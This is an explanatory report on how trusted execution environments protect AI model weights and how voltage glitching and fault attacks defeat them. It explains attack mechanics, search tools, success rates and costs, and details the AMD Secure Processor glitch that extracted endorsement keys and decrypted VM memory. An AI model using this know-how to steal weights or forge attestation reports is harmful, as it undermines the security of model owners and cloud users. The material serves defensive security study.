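# Voltage and electromagnetic attacks on trusted execution environments, and what they cost

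## What trusted execution environments protect, and from whom

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor designed to stop even the machine's operator from reading or changing the code and data inside it. On an ordinary server, the administrator controls the operating system and the hypervisor (the program that runs several virtual machines on one physical machine), and can use them to read anything in memory. A company that rents servers from a cloud provider therefore has to trust the provider and its staff, and rely on them to keep intruders out. With a TEE, it has to trust the chip and its manufacturer instead.

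AI developers use or consider TEEs mainly to protect model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up most of a model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, puts the number of weights in today's largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion. Anyone who obtains the weights and the model's architecture can run the model without the owner's involvement. Encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but the processor needs them unencrypted to run the model. Homomorphic encryption would allow computation on encrypted data, but it is still too slow for models of this size.

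*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines a trusted execution environment (TEE) by three properties that the hardware is meant to supply: confidentiality, integrity (no one outside can alter the protected memory unnoticed) and remote attestation, a signed report that proves to a distant party what hardware and software the chip is running. The report's signature traces back to the manufacturer's root of trust, a component fixed in hardware that must behave correctly for every later security check to be reliable. Because a TEE has to withstand people who have physical possession of the machine, attacking the hardware is an obvious approach. An attacker can, for instance, disturb the chip's supply voltage or record the electromagnetic fields it emits.

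### The main types

| Technology | What it isolates | Is its working memory encrypted? | Remote attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program, called an enclave | Yes | Yes |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Yes | Yes |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine, called a trust domain | Yes | Yes |
| Arm TrustZone | A "secure world" beside the normal operating system | Not by the isolation itself | None built in |
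| NVIDIA confidential GPU | Work on a GPU attached to a confidential virtual machine | Not on Hopper; accounts differ on Blackwell | Yes |

Software Guard Extensions (SGX) requires the programmer to split an application into a trusted part, the enclave, and an untrusted part. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) describes the attacker in SGX's threat model as someone who controls the operating system, hypervisor and BIOS, and can start, pause or destroy enclaves at will.

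A confidential virtual machine makes the split unnecessary because the whole virtual machine runs inside the TEE. In 2016, AMD gave each virtual machine its own memory encryption key, and in 2017 it began encrypting the contents of the processor's registers whenever control passed to the hypervisor. The hypervisor could still overwrite the encrypted memory or replace it with an old copy. SEV-SNP, which AMD (2020) describes in a white paper, prevents software attackers from doing this by using a table that records the owner of every 4-kilobyte page of memory. The processor refuses writes from anyone but the owner, and a virtual machine that reads a private page gets either the value it last wrote or an error.

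Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) work similarly. Intel's white paper describes a signed software module between the hypervisor and the protected virtual machines, called trust domains, each of which has its own temporary key. A one-bit tag marks each line of memory that belongs to a trust domain. If outside software tries to read such a line, the hardware returns a fixed pattern, so the hypervisor cannot see even the encrypted bytes. An optional cryptographic integrity mode adds a short authentication code to every line.

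TrustZone, which Arm has built into its Cortex-A processors since 2004, chiefly for mobile devices, is older and simpler. It uses access control to reserve certain regions of memory and certain peripherals for the secure world. It has no remote attestation of its own, and Wang and Oswald point out that without attestation a distant party cannot verify the state in which the TEE started. TrustZone alone is therefore unsuitable for a developer who wants to send weights to someone else's server.

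Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so protection has to reach beyond the CPU. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation, the H100, and extended it in the later Blackwell generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the GPU needs a TEE on the host CPU and that all traffic on the PCIe link between them is encrypted and authenticated.

*Confidential LLM Inference* and *CloakLM* (2026) agree that an H100 GPU does not encrypt its own memory, but they disagree about Blackwell. According to *CloakLM*, the hardware in both generations controls who may read the memory, but the weights are stored there as plaintext, because a GPU reads them on every pass through the model and encryption would slow each access too much. *Confidential LLM Inference* says Blackwell's B100 does encrypt its memory, but it did not test this because no cloud provider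 then offered that chip in confidential mode. *CloakLM* is later and gives an engineering reason, so plaintext is the more cautious assumption for both generations.

### How weights and keys pass through the system

Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a reference design for confidential inference, which means running a model inside a TEE. With a confidential GPU attached, the design works as follows.

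1. The model's owner encrypts the weights with a data key and puts the encrypted file into ordinary cloud storage. Until then the weights exist in plain form on the owner's systems, unless the owner also trained the model inside a TEE.
2. The cloud provider's machine starts the TEE and copies the encrypted weights into it. The program that will load the model contains no secrets, because anyone with the program file could extract them.
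3. The TEE creates a short-lived key pair and obtains an attestation report that includes the public half. It sends the report to a key server, which holds either the data key or a second key that unlocks it.
4. The key server checks the signature on the report. It also compares the measurements in it, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the loaded software, with the expected values. If everything matches, it encrypts the data key with the short-lived public key and sends it back. The provider's machine relays this message and cannot open it.
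5. The TEE recovers the data key and decrypts the weights. Both now exist in plain form inside the processor. Whatever the processor writes out to its memory modules, it encrypts again with a memory key that never leaves the chip.
6. The TEE re-encrypts the weights for the journey to the GPU. The GPU decrypts them, keeps them in its own memory and uses them for every word the model produces.

On a machine with Intel TDX and Blackwell GPUs, a verifier checks the CPU's and GPU's reports together, and the GPU releases the keys for the encrypted link only after the check succeeds. In another variant, the GPU gets the data key directly, so the CPU only forwards encrypted data and needs no TEE.

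The weights are therefore unencrypted in the CPU and GPU while the model is in service. The data key is a far smaller target, since an AES key is at most 32 bytes and a large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes. An attacker who has the key can decrypt a stolen copy of the stored file anywhere, at any time.

The protection therefore depends heavily on where the key server runs. If the cloud provider runs it, an intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account there can change the access policy and decrypt the weights without touching the TEE. The owner can avoid this by running the key server on a separate machine, but then has to build and secure it. The key server can also run inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* as requiring the key server to be inside the TEE for its two highest security levels, which are meant to withstand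 attackers ranging from leading cyber-capable institutions to the most capable states. At those levels, RAND also wants the TEE to protect against physical attacks.

### Why an endorsement key is worth more than one machine's memory

The key server in step 4 can check only a signature, not the machine itself. That signature depends on the endorsement key, the chip-specific secret key that either signs attestation reports or certifies the key that signs them.

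In TDX, the CPU first produces a report with an authentication code that only the same machine can check. An SGX enclave called the quoting enclave checks this code and then signs the report with an attestation key, so that outsiders can verify it too. A machine-specific key, which Intel calls the provisioning certification key, certifies the attestation key and is TDX's equivalent of the endorsement key.

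An attacker who reads a server's memory gets the data it is processing at the time, while one who extracts its endorsement key can forge attestation reports. According to CyberInsider's coverage of TEE.fail, an attack on the memory bus, the holder of a stolen Intel certification key can generate valid SGX and TDX reports without a real enclave. Such an attacker could run their own program on an unprotected computer, present a report that describes the genuine model loader, and receive the data key. The encrypted weights are easier to get, since the threat model for confidential inference already assumes that the attacker controls the storage.

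If a key server accepts any genuine chip of a given type, an attacker does not need to attack the machine that holds the model. They can buy a chip of that type and work on it in private for as long as it takes. Failed attempts would take time and might destroy some hardware, but would alert nobody.

Two measures can limit this. A key server can be set to accept only chips that the owner or the provider is known to possess, and a manufacturer that learns of a theft can revoke the certificate. Intel points to the first measure in its response to two memory-bus attacks, noting that platform owners can identify their platform certificates and so show which machines they physically control.

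### Physical attacks, active and passive

A physical attack works on the hardware itself and normally requires access to it, if only briefly. Such access is plausible in a data centre. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) names several possible routes, including technicians and contractors with access to the racks, tampering during delivery, and access compelled by a government. Its own attack needs one brief visit to install a small circuit board.

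Wang and Oswald distinguish active attacks from passive ones. In an active attack, or fault injection, the attacker causes the chip to make an error, such as accepting a signature it should reject. Voltage fault injection, also called voltage glitching, causes the error by briefly disturbing the supply voltage at a chosen moment. In a passive attack, the chip works correctly and the attacker only measures it. A chip's power consumption and electromagnetic fields vary with the data it processes. The fields can therefore leak information about secret data, and this leak is called an electromagnetic side channel.

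Wang and Oswald also sort fault attacks by how invasive they are. Voltage glitching is considered non-invasive because it leaves the chip's package intact. Laser attacks require opening the package at least partly, and placing probes on the circuit inside is more invasive still. Voltage attacks can also overlap with software attacks, because privileged software can change the voltage on some processors.

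Memory encryption does little against voltage glitches or electromagnetic measurements, because both reach circuits inside the chip. The encryption engine sits at the edge of the chip, on the path to the memory modules. Data on the inner side of the engine, including in the caches, is unencrypted, as Intel (2026) states in its technical paper on memory protection.

### What the manufacturers promise

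In a passage quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, says the aim is to make access by a machine's operator "not an economically or logically viable attack during execution". It does not require perfect protection, and each manufacturer decides which attacks its own products are meant to resist.

An Intel trust domain relies on the CPU hardware, the TDX module, Intel's signed startup code and the quoting enclave. Intel treats everything else as untrusted, including the hypervisor, the BIOS, attached devices and the platform's administrator. It does not promise that a trust domain will keep running, because the hypervisor can stop it at any time.

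The technical paper of April 2026 treats software and physical attacks on memory separately. Against software attacks, Intel claims to protect confidentiality and integrity, and to protect against replay, in which an attacker restores old data. Against physical attacks, it claims only partial protection of confidentiality and none against replay. Integrity has no protection against physical attacks in the default mode and partial protection in the cryptographic integrity mode.

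The protection is partial because, under one key, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. An attacker who watches those bytes change can build up a dictionary of what they stand for, though one who sees them only once, for instance by removing the memory modules and reading them elsewhere (a cold boot attack), learns little. Intel's older, undated TDX white paper claimed somewhat more protection, listing the capture and modification of data on the memory interface among the attacks that TDX helps to resist.

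Intel applied this position to WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks published in 2025 that used an interposer, a circuit board placed between a processor and its memory module to observe or alter the traffic between them. Intel said that such attacks fall outside what its memory encryption covers and that it would not issue a vulnerability identifier for them. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement about the later attack of that name, left this statement unchanged. Intel also expects software inside the TEE to prevent its pattern of memory accesses from revealing secrets to other software, as it repeated in Intel's *TDXRay* (2026).

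**AMD.** SEV-SNP requires trust in AMD's chip, the protected virtual machine and the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip that runs the security firmware. AMD assumes that the hypervisor, the BIOS, other virtual machines and attached devices are malicious and may work together. Its 2020 white paper includes cold boot attacks in the threat model. It excludes attacks on the integrity of memory while the virtual machine is running, such as manipulation of the memory bus, which it describes as very complex and requiring a high level of access and resources. It also excludes side channels through shared processor structures such as caches, leaving software to defend against them.

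AMD's later wording is broader. In its 2025 bulletin on TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, AMD announced no mitigations, saying that "physical vector attacks" are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Taken literally, that phrase includes voltage glitching and electromagnetic measurement, whereas Intel's statements above concern memory and the memory bus. AMD does sometimes fix vulnerabilities outside its threat model. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one that requires physical access and could let an attacker run code on the Secure Processor. AMD released firmware against it in December 2025 as an additional layer of defence.

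**NVIDIA.** In confidential mode, the H100 GPU blocks the hypervisor from reading its memory, according to ACM Queue. NVIDIA presents the feature as protection for proprietary weights during inference and, on its larger Blackwell systems, extends it across up to eight GPUs with encrypted links between them. Outsiders know less about how it works than about how the CPU technologies work. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct the system from scattered disclosures and from experiments on the GPU's kernel module, the only part with public source code. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a press summary, reports that NVIDIA, like Intel and AMD, excludes physical attacks from its threat model, but does not specify which attacks NVIDIA means.

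## How a voltage glitch makes a processor fail

A processor computes correctly only while its supply voltage is within a rated range. Registers store values, and logic gates between the registers calculate new ones. A clock ticks at a fixed rate, and on each tick every register stores whatever value is at its input. The clock must be slow enough for the slowest signal to arrive in time. Voltage glitching slows the signals without slowing the clock, so some registers store their inputs before the logic has finished calculating them.

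### From a low voltage to a wrong value

Between two ticks, the following condition has to hold:

register delay + logic delay + setup time ≤ clock period

The register delay is the time a register takes to output its new value. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor with End-to-End Design Automation* (He, Su and Yang, 2025) defines the setup time as how long before the clock tick the next register's input must be ready.

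A gate changes its output by charging or discharging a tiny capacitance. At a lower voltage its transistors pass less current, so the change takes longer. A common approximation is:

gate delay ∝ V / (V − Vt)^α

Here V is the supply voltage, Vt is the threshold voltage at which a transistor begins to conduct properly, and α is a constant of the manufacturing process. As V approaches Vt, the delay rises steeply.

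*Ring Oscillator Physical Unclonable Function with Multi Level Supply Voltages* (2012) fitted this law to simulated gates in an old 90-nanometre process and obtained a Vt of 0.6 volts and an α of 1.54. With those values and a normal supply of 1.2 volts, the delay grows by 55% at 1.0 volt, more than doubles at 0.9 and reaches 3.6 times its normal value at 0.8. Ignoring register delay and setup time, a path that normally takes 80% of the clock period would fail just below 1.09 volts, while one that takes 40% would work down to about 0.87 volts. Newer chips have other constants, but a voltage drop still tends to make the longest paths fail first.

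A glitch can corrupt one result and leave the rest of the chip running. *TuRaN* (2022) describes three voltage bands: a safe margin where nothing goes wrong, a critical region where timing faults occur, and a range below the minimum voltage where the system stops. The attacker wants the timing faults of the critical region, but only for a moment.

Experiments support this account. *Chypnosis* (2025) tested a reprogrammable chip and attributed wrong register contents at low voltage to registers failing to store their input in time. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fault injection, cites an experiment in which clock glitches and voltage glitches produced identical faults, as expected if both break the timing condition.

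The data also affect which bits go wrong. Lu (2019), in *Injecting Software Vulnerabilities with Voltage Glitching*, analysed an inverter, the simplest gate, and found that a glitch disturbs it only if its output is high or about to go high. Lu concluded that long chains of gates, such as those in a processor's arithmetic unit, are the best targets. According to *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* (2018), timing errors in arithmetic tend to affect the most significant bits first, so the result can be far off. The outcome also depends partly on chance, because a register that catches a signal halfway between 0 and 1 can settle on either value. An identical glitch may therefore work on one attempt and fail on the next.

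### What a wrong value does to a program

*Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman, 2020) describes how a single flipped bit can affect different instructions. If the bit flips while the processor is fetching or decoding an instruction, it can turn that instruction into another one. During a load from memory, it can change the address, so the processor reads unrelated data. It can also change the outcome of a comparison or make a conditional branch go the wrong way.

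Attackers often try to make the processor skip an instruction or replace it with one that has no effect. *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* (2014) notes that researchers had observed this on several processor architectures and with several injection methods. A fault could also prevent just part of an instruction from taking effect. For processors that check the bounds of each memory access in hardware, *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) describes a fault that suppresses the check but lets the access proceed.

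When a device starts, its boot program loads the next piece of software, checks the manufacturer's signature and branches to an error routine if the check fails. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) explains that if a glitch makes the processor skip that branch, it continues as if the software were genuine. The cryptography still correctly rejects the signature, but the program never acts on the result. The security company NCC Group did this to a MediaTek mobile chip in 2020. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) gives the attack's success rate as 15% to 23%.

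**Corrupting a comparison.** Lu attacked the PlayStation Vita, a games console whose boot program refuses to load a file above a certain size. A glitch defeated the size comparison, in effect creating a software bug, and the oversized file then overwrote the running program. This let Lu run his own code and read out protected startup software.

Faulty comparisons can also expose a small machine-learning model. *BarkBeetle* (Wang, Sander and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of comparisons. Forcing individual comparisons to go the wrong way and observing the answers revealed the features and thresholds that the tree used. The example tree had only 11 end points, and repeated glitch attempts added about 1,900 queries. A language model with billions of weights has no short list of comparisons to recover.

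An attacker can recover an encryption key by comparing a correct and a faulty encryption of the same data. In the last round of the AES cipher, each output byte is c = S(v) ⊕ k, where v is an intermediate value, S is a public substitution table, k is a byte of the round key and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. Suppose a glitch flips one bit of v. For each of the 256 possible values of k, the attacker calculates v from the correct and faulty outputs, and keeps the guess only if the two results differ in exactly one bit. Yuce and colleagues report that about eight guesses remain on average, and that a second fault identifies the correct one. For AES-128, the attacker needs 32 faults to recover the whole round key, and can then calculate the original key from it.

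Voltage glitches rarely flip exactly one chosen bit. A more tolerant method assumes only that few bits are wrong, and combines evidence from several faults of increasing strength. It needs 68 faults on average to recover the full round key.

Signing keys can be even more vulnerable to glitches. An RSA signature uses a public number N, the product of two secret primes p and q. To save time, many implementations calculate the signature separately for p and q, then combine the halves. If a glitch spoils only the p half, the difference between the correct and faulty signatures is a multiple of q but not of p. The greatest common divisor of that difference and N is therefore q, so one faulty signature can be enough to break the key. Researchers have mounted related attacks on elliptic-curve cryptography. Such attacks are relevant to remote attestation because an endorsement key is a signing key.

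A glitch can also let an attacker read a key directly, without cryptanalysis. Bittner and colleagues attacked NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a chip used in cars, by glitching the processor that serves as its root of trust. They re-enabled a hidden test program that NVIDIA disables in shipped products, ran their own code with the highest privileges and extracted the keys that decrypt later startup software. NVIDIA confirmed that faults affect this chip and earlier ones, and said newer Tegra chips have countermeasures.

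### Ways to make the voltage drop

The most direct way to glitch the voltage is to short the supply line to ground for an instant. Lu points out that the circuit's electrical properties make the voltage ring up and down rather than drop cleanly, so an attacker can hardly predict what will happen inside the chip and has to find out by trial and error. Larger chips also have several separate supplies, and the attacker must find the one that feeds the targeted part.

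On many boards, the processor sets a voltage regulator's output by sending it commands. An attacker who can send commands over the same connection can make the regulator itself produce the glitch. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), which reports an attack on AMD's security processor, describes both this method and the short circuit.

A software attack needs no physical access to the machine, because it misuses the processor's own mechanism for lowering voltage and clock frequency to save energy. Yuce and colleagues describe an attack in which a malicious driver on one core changed the voltage and frequency of another. The attack revealed a key held in Arm TrustZone and loaded an unauthorised program into the secure world. The equipment cost is zero, but the attacker controls the timing less precisely than with external hardware.

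### The search for a working glitch

A glitch has three main settings: how far the voltage falls, when the drop begins and how long it lasts. A drop that is too weak has no effect, and one that is too strong crashes the chip. Even a drop of the right strength is useless if it misses the targeted instruction.

To time a glitch to hit a particular instruction, the attacker needs an observable event shortly before that instruction, such as traffic between the processor and a storage chip. The delay between the two should vary as little as possible. Bittner and colleagues give the example of the circuits that generate a chip's internal clock, which take a varying time to stabilise after startup. An event after they have stabilised is therefore a better reference than one before.

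Lu tried every combination of timing and duration overnight until one worked. Most failed attempts restarted the console. Its designers had added a random wait after a failed check so that an attacker could not easily tell from these restarts which check had failed. The settings Lu found worked more than 80% of the time, provided that nobody moved or touched the equipment.

### How long an attacker has to wait

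Suppose that the attacker has a working setting, that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that an attempt takes time t, including any restart. The average waiting time is then:

mean waiting time = t / p

If each attempt takes time t and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this reaches 95% after about 3/p attempts, which take about 3t/p, or about three times the average wait.

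A low success rate is not a great obstacle if attempts are quick. Liu and colleagues compare an attack that succeeds 1% of the time at 10 attempts a minute with one that succeeds 0.1% of the time at 1,000 attempts a minute. The first takes ten minutes on average to succeed, and the second takes one minute. For a 95% chance of success, an attacker needs about 30 minutes with the first and 3 minutes with the second.

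The formula assumes that p stays constant and attempts are independent. Neither assumption holds during the search, when the attacker keeps changing the settings. If no setting in the search range works, every attempt will fail. Even a good setting can stop working if the temperature changes or someone moves the equipment. Some devices also limit the number of attempts, for example by erasing a key after repeated failures. If a device allows only 20 attempts at a 1% success rate, the attacker has an 18% chance of success, no matter how much time is available.

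Attacks that need two glitches in the same run are much slower. If each glitch independently works 1% of the time, both work in one run out of 10,000 on average. Liu and colleagues say researchers generally consider tuning several glitches jointly too complex, but Bittner and colleagues cite a successful multi-glitch attack on the startup program of a common microcontroller.

### GlitchLab

Software can shorten the search considerably. *GlitchLab* (Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) presents a commercial system from Keysight, a maker of test equipment, that uses earlier results to choose each new glitch. It treats the delay as determining whether the glitch hits the right operation, and the voltage and duration as determining how severe the glitch is. A deep, short voltage drop can have much the same effect as a shallow, long one.

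The system sorts results into five classes: normal operation, a crash or timeout, an irrelevant fault, the desired fault and a missing timing signal. This tells it more than a bare success or failure would. It has two search methods:

- **RL-Q** divides the possible voltages and delays into regions and keeps a running score for each. Within a region, it tries a longer glitch after normal operation and a shorter one after a crash, which quickly narrows the range.
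- **SOBAS** uses random forests, a standard machine-learning technique, to predict the result of each setting. Once it has found the desired fault, it favours settings that are likely to produce the fault again, unlikely to crash the chip and still uncertain enough to be informative.

The target was the STM32F407, a 168 MHz microcontroller far simpler than a server processor. It was on a test board and ran without an operating system. Hossain and colleagues used three boards of the same model and ran each method ten times on each of three programs, with a limit of 5,000 attempts per run. The table gives medians for the first desired fault. The times in the last column follow from the speed-ups the paper reports.

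| Desired fault | RL-Q | SOBAS | Faster of two general-purpose search methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES output suitable for key recovery | 2.7 s (25 attempts) | 5.2 s (52 attempts) | About 56 minutes |
| Early exit from a loop | 2.2 s (50 attempts) | 4.1 s (94 attempts) | About 1.8 minutes |
| Acceptance of a wrong password | 34 s (698 attempts) | 142 s (3,188 attempts) | None within the limit |

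The comparison is biased towards the new methods because they searched a delay range that Hossain and colleagues had already narrowed to about 10% of the full span for AES, 3% for the password check and 1% for the loop, while the general-purpose methods searched the full span. The times exclude the work of narrowing the range. One way to narrow it was to inspect the program and add a timing signal just before the targeted instruction, which an attacker usually cannot do. Another was to analyse recordings of the chip's activity, which an attacker can do if the recordings are repeatable. In one AES run over the full span, RL-Q needed roughly 600 attempts to find its first fault, which would take about a minute at the pace of the other AES runs.

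An attacker who finds a fault once may not be able to repeat it. RL-Q found the password fault sooner, but only 0.16% of its attempts on that program produced it, compared with 3.4% for SOBAS. At the pace of the median runs, the waiting-time formula gives one success every 30 seconds for RL-Q and every 1.3 seconds for SOBAS. Such percentages depend on the search as much as on the chip. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026), which also used adaptive searches, warns against reading its fault counts as estimates of how vulnerable each program is.

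Hossain and colleagues assumed that the attacker could already glitch the supply, and they did not carry out the final key recovery. They do not claim that their results transfer to other chips or to production software. Their timings show that the search can take seconds or minutes on an easy, well-prepared target, but give little indication of how much preparation a server processor would require. According to Liu and colleagues, a fast clock or several cores would not by themselves protect such a processor, and a higher clock frequency can even raise the success rate.

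### Other ways to inject faults

Clock glitching shortens a clock period instead of slowing the logic, but it requires an external clock input, which many chips do not use. Electromagnetic fault injection sends a pulse from a small coil above the chip and disturbs a region a few millimetres across, without opening the package. A laser can target a single transistor and flip its value directly, but the attacker must first expose the silicon. Liu and colleagues estimate that the equipment costs roughly $50 to $600 for voltage or clock glitching, $4,000 to over $10,000 for electromagnetic pulses and $500 to over $50,000 for lasers. Voltage glitching is cheap and can be precise in time, but it disturbs everything on the same supply. The choice of method also depends on the target's weak points. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026) lists successful voltage, electromagnetic and laser attacks on the RP2350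 microcontroller, aimed at different steps of its startup and key protection.

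## Voltage attacks on real trusted execution environments

The fullest published account of a voltage glitch against a server TEE is the 2021 paper *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, by Robert Buhren, Hans Niklas Jacob, Thilo Krachenfels and Jean-Pierre Seifert of the Technische Universität Berlin. They attacked AMD's Epyc server processors of the Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 generations. These were then the only AMD generations on the market that supported Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), the family of technologies that includes SEV-SNP. With parts costing about $42, the team ran its own code on the chip's security processor. From there it could decrypt a virtual machine's memory and extract endorsement keys.

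### Why the team attacked the security processor

To read the contents of confidential virtual machines, the Berlin team glitched the AMD Secure Processor, a small Arm core that manages the memory encryption keys and signs attestation reports. The hypervisor runs on the main cores and cannot reach those keys. An attacker could also try to glitch the virtual machine's own computations. VoltPillager, an attack on Intel SGX published the same year, did this to enclaves.

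An attacker who targets the Secure Processor can retry quickly after a crash. The processor starts as soon as the chip has power, so the attacker can reset the chip and try again about three seconds later. Glitching a running virtual machine would require restarting the server and setting up the virtual machine after every crash, as well as finding a useful fault for each operating system and application. Once the attacker's code runs on the Secure Processor, it can decrypt the memory of any SEV virtual machine on that server, whatever software the virtual machine runs.

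The team also did not need to run any program on the target while searching for a working glitch. They monitored traffic between the Secure Processor and the flash chip that stores its firmware to tell when to glitch and whether the glitch had worked. A microcontroller lowered the voltage by sending commands to the regulator that supplies the Secure Processor's part of the chip, the method that VoltPillager had introduced on Intel boards.

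### The boot check that failed

The Secure Processor begins with a boot program in read-only memory, which AMD cannot update after manufacture. A normal start has three stages:

1. The boot program loads AMD's public key from the flash chip. It computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the key and compares it with a hash stored in the read-only memory.
2. It uses the public key to check the signature on the next piece of software, a small operating system.
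3. That operating system loads and checks the SEV firmware, which manages confidential virtual machines.

The team replaced AMD's public key in the flash chip with its own and signed its own software with the matching private key. Normally the boot program would find that the key's hash was wrong and stop, but a glitch during the comparison made it accept the key. The attack needed only this one fault, because the software's signature was valid under the accepted key and passed the signature check in stage 2.

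To find when the comparison happened, the team recorded two starts, one with the genuine key in the flash chip and one with a single bit of the key changed. In both recordings, traffic paused after the key had loaded. It resumed only with the genuine key, so the check had to fall within that pause.

On Zen 3, AMD also encrypted the firmware. The team found the decryption scheme by studying the boot program it had extracted from a Zen 2 chip. Software cannot read the scheme's top-level key, but software on the Secure Processor can have the hardware decrypt data with it. The team's code used this to obtain the next key down, which was enough to decrypt the firmware.

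### Time, success rates and cost

For each processor, the team spent about 30 minutes narrowing the range of settings by hand. An automatic search then tried random settings within that range and produced a first success in less than six hours. Preparing the Zen 3 target took less than four hours, including the search.

The reset circuit limited the team to one attempt every 3.14 seconds, or slightly more than 1,100 an hour. The table gives the results for the final, narrowest range of settings. The second-to-last column shows the waiting time, t / p, calculated from the team's counts.

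| Processor | Successes / attempts | Success rate | Mean wait by the formula | Mean wait reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epyc 7281 (Zen 1) | 36 / 18,309 | 0.197% | 27 min | 13.5 min |
| Epyc 7272 (Zen 2) | 6 / 3,467 | 0.173% | 30 min | Between the other two |
| Epyc 72F3 (Zen 3) | 6 / 4,653 | 0.129% | 41 min | 46.5 min |

The formula does not reproduce the reported means. For Zen 3 the gap is small, and six successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If attempts were independent, the data would be compatible with a mean wait of about 19 to 111 minutes. For Zen 1 the range is 19 to 38 minutes, so chance alone does not easily explain the reported mean of 13.5 minutes.

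*One Glitch to Rule Them All* reports that the successes were not evenly spread over time, so its success rates do not give a reliable worst-case time. The uneven spread suggests that the chance of success changed during the runs. Three times the mean wait, about 2.3 hours on Zen 3, is therefore only a rough estimate of the time needed for a 95% chance of success.

The team made far more attempts in its research than an attack would need. On Zen 3 it made 486,695 attempts, equivalent to almost 18 days of continuous running, and 0.035% of them succeeded. Narrowing the settings raised the success rate nearly fourfold.

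The $42 covers a microcontroller at about $30 and a device for rewriting flash chips at about $12. It excludes the processor and motherboard, the computer that directed the attempts, and the logic analyser (an instrument that records digital signals) that the team used to read its program's output. It also excludes expertise, probably the largest item. Buhren and Seifert had already published an analysis of the Zen 1 security firmware in 2019. The slides for *One Glitch to Rule Them All* list free tools for unpacking, modifying and emulating AMD's firmware, along with the attack code. The original team therefore did much of the one-off work, and a later attacker could start from what it published.

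### Decrypting memory on the spot

SEV includes a debugging command that decrypts a virtual machine's memory, but the firmware allows it only if the owner enabled debugging at launch. The team changed the firmware to ignore the owner's choice and tested the change on a Zen 2 server with the latest SEV firmware available.

Remote attestation does not reveal the altered firmware. The measurement in the report describes the virtual machine's initial state, which the firmware does not change, and the report's signature is still genuine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design for confidential inference passes both the data key and the weights through the CPU's TEE, so an attacker with this access could copy either.

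The attacker must have physical access to the server that runs the virtual machine, or move the virtual machine to a server prepared in advance. A cloud administrator may be able to move it with ordinary maintenance tools. The microcontroller is small enough to stay inside a standard server case, and with minor changes it could run the attack without a separate computer. The server would take longer to start, because the microcontroller keeps resetting it until a glitch works. The team acknowledged that access controls and constant surveillance in data centres make such tampering difficult.

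### Extracting keys that work elsewhere

An attacker can instead glitch a purchased Epyc processor and forge attestation reports with its endorsement key, without touching the victim's server.

*One Glitch to Rule Them All* explains how this could expose a virtual machine when a cloud provider moves it between servers. Under SEV-SNP, a helper virtual machine called a migration agent can handle the move and receives the key that protects the exported memory. An attacker who forges the attestation report could persuade the owner to accept a malicious migration agent, which would then decrypt the memory. On older versions of SEV, the stolen key has to come from a chip of the same generation as the victim's. A rogue administrator may also have to get the key signed by the cloud provider's own certificate authority.

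The experiments do not cover every step of these scenarios. The team extracted the older type of endorsement key from all three processors and the newer, versioned type from the Zen 3 chip. As proof, it published signatures over the paper's title that anyone can check against public keys from AMD's servers. It did not report a complete migration attack on SEV-SNP. The team tested the Zen 3 chip in a motherboard that did not officially support it, though the Secure Processor did start.

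A key server that accepts any genuine Epyc chip could also accept a forged report, even without a migration. The attacker needs to perform the extraction only once, so attacking another key server that accepts the same chip adds almost nothing to the hardware cost.

### Why versioned keys did not help

The older endorsement key was permanent. If an attacker exploited a firmware bug to steal it, a later update could fix the bug, but the stolen key would still work and could not be revoked. With SEV-SNP, AMD introduced the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which changes whenever the firmware's security version changes. A key server can then refuse reports signed under an old version.

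The chip derives this key from a secret fixed in its hardware by hashing the secret repeatedly. In simplified form, with H as the hash function and s₂₅₅ as the starting secret, the secret for version v is:

s_v = H applied (255 − v) times to s₂₅₅

Version 5 therefore needs 250 hashes and version 6 needs 249. Anyone who has the version 5 secret can hash it once to get version 4, but would have to reverse the hash to get version 6, which is practically impossible. If an attacker stole the version 5 secret through a firmware bug, it would stop working once key servers required version 6. The real scheme repeats this calculation for eight version numbers, four of them reserved for future use. The other four cover the boot software, its operating environment, the SEV-SNP firmware and the main cores' microcode.

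The glitch defeated this protection because the boot program reads the version from the software it loads. Normally AMD's signature prevents the attacker from altering the version. After the glitch, the attacker can sign the software instead and claim the highest possible version. The boot program then outputs secrets from the top of the chain, and the attacker can calculate the rest on an ordinary computer.

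AMD's support for downgrades made the attack easier still. The boot program also passes on the secret for the version below the current one, so that a server can report an older firmware version. With both secrets, one glitch gives the attacker the endorsement keys for every combination of versions. The weakness is that the key is tied to a version number the software declares for itself. The team proposed tying it to a hash of the software instead.

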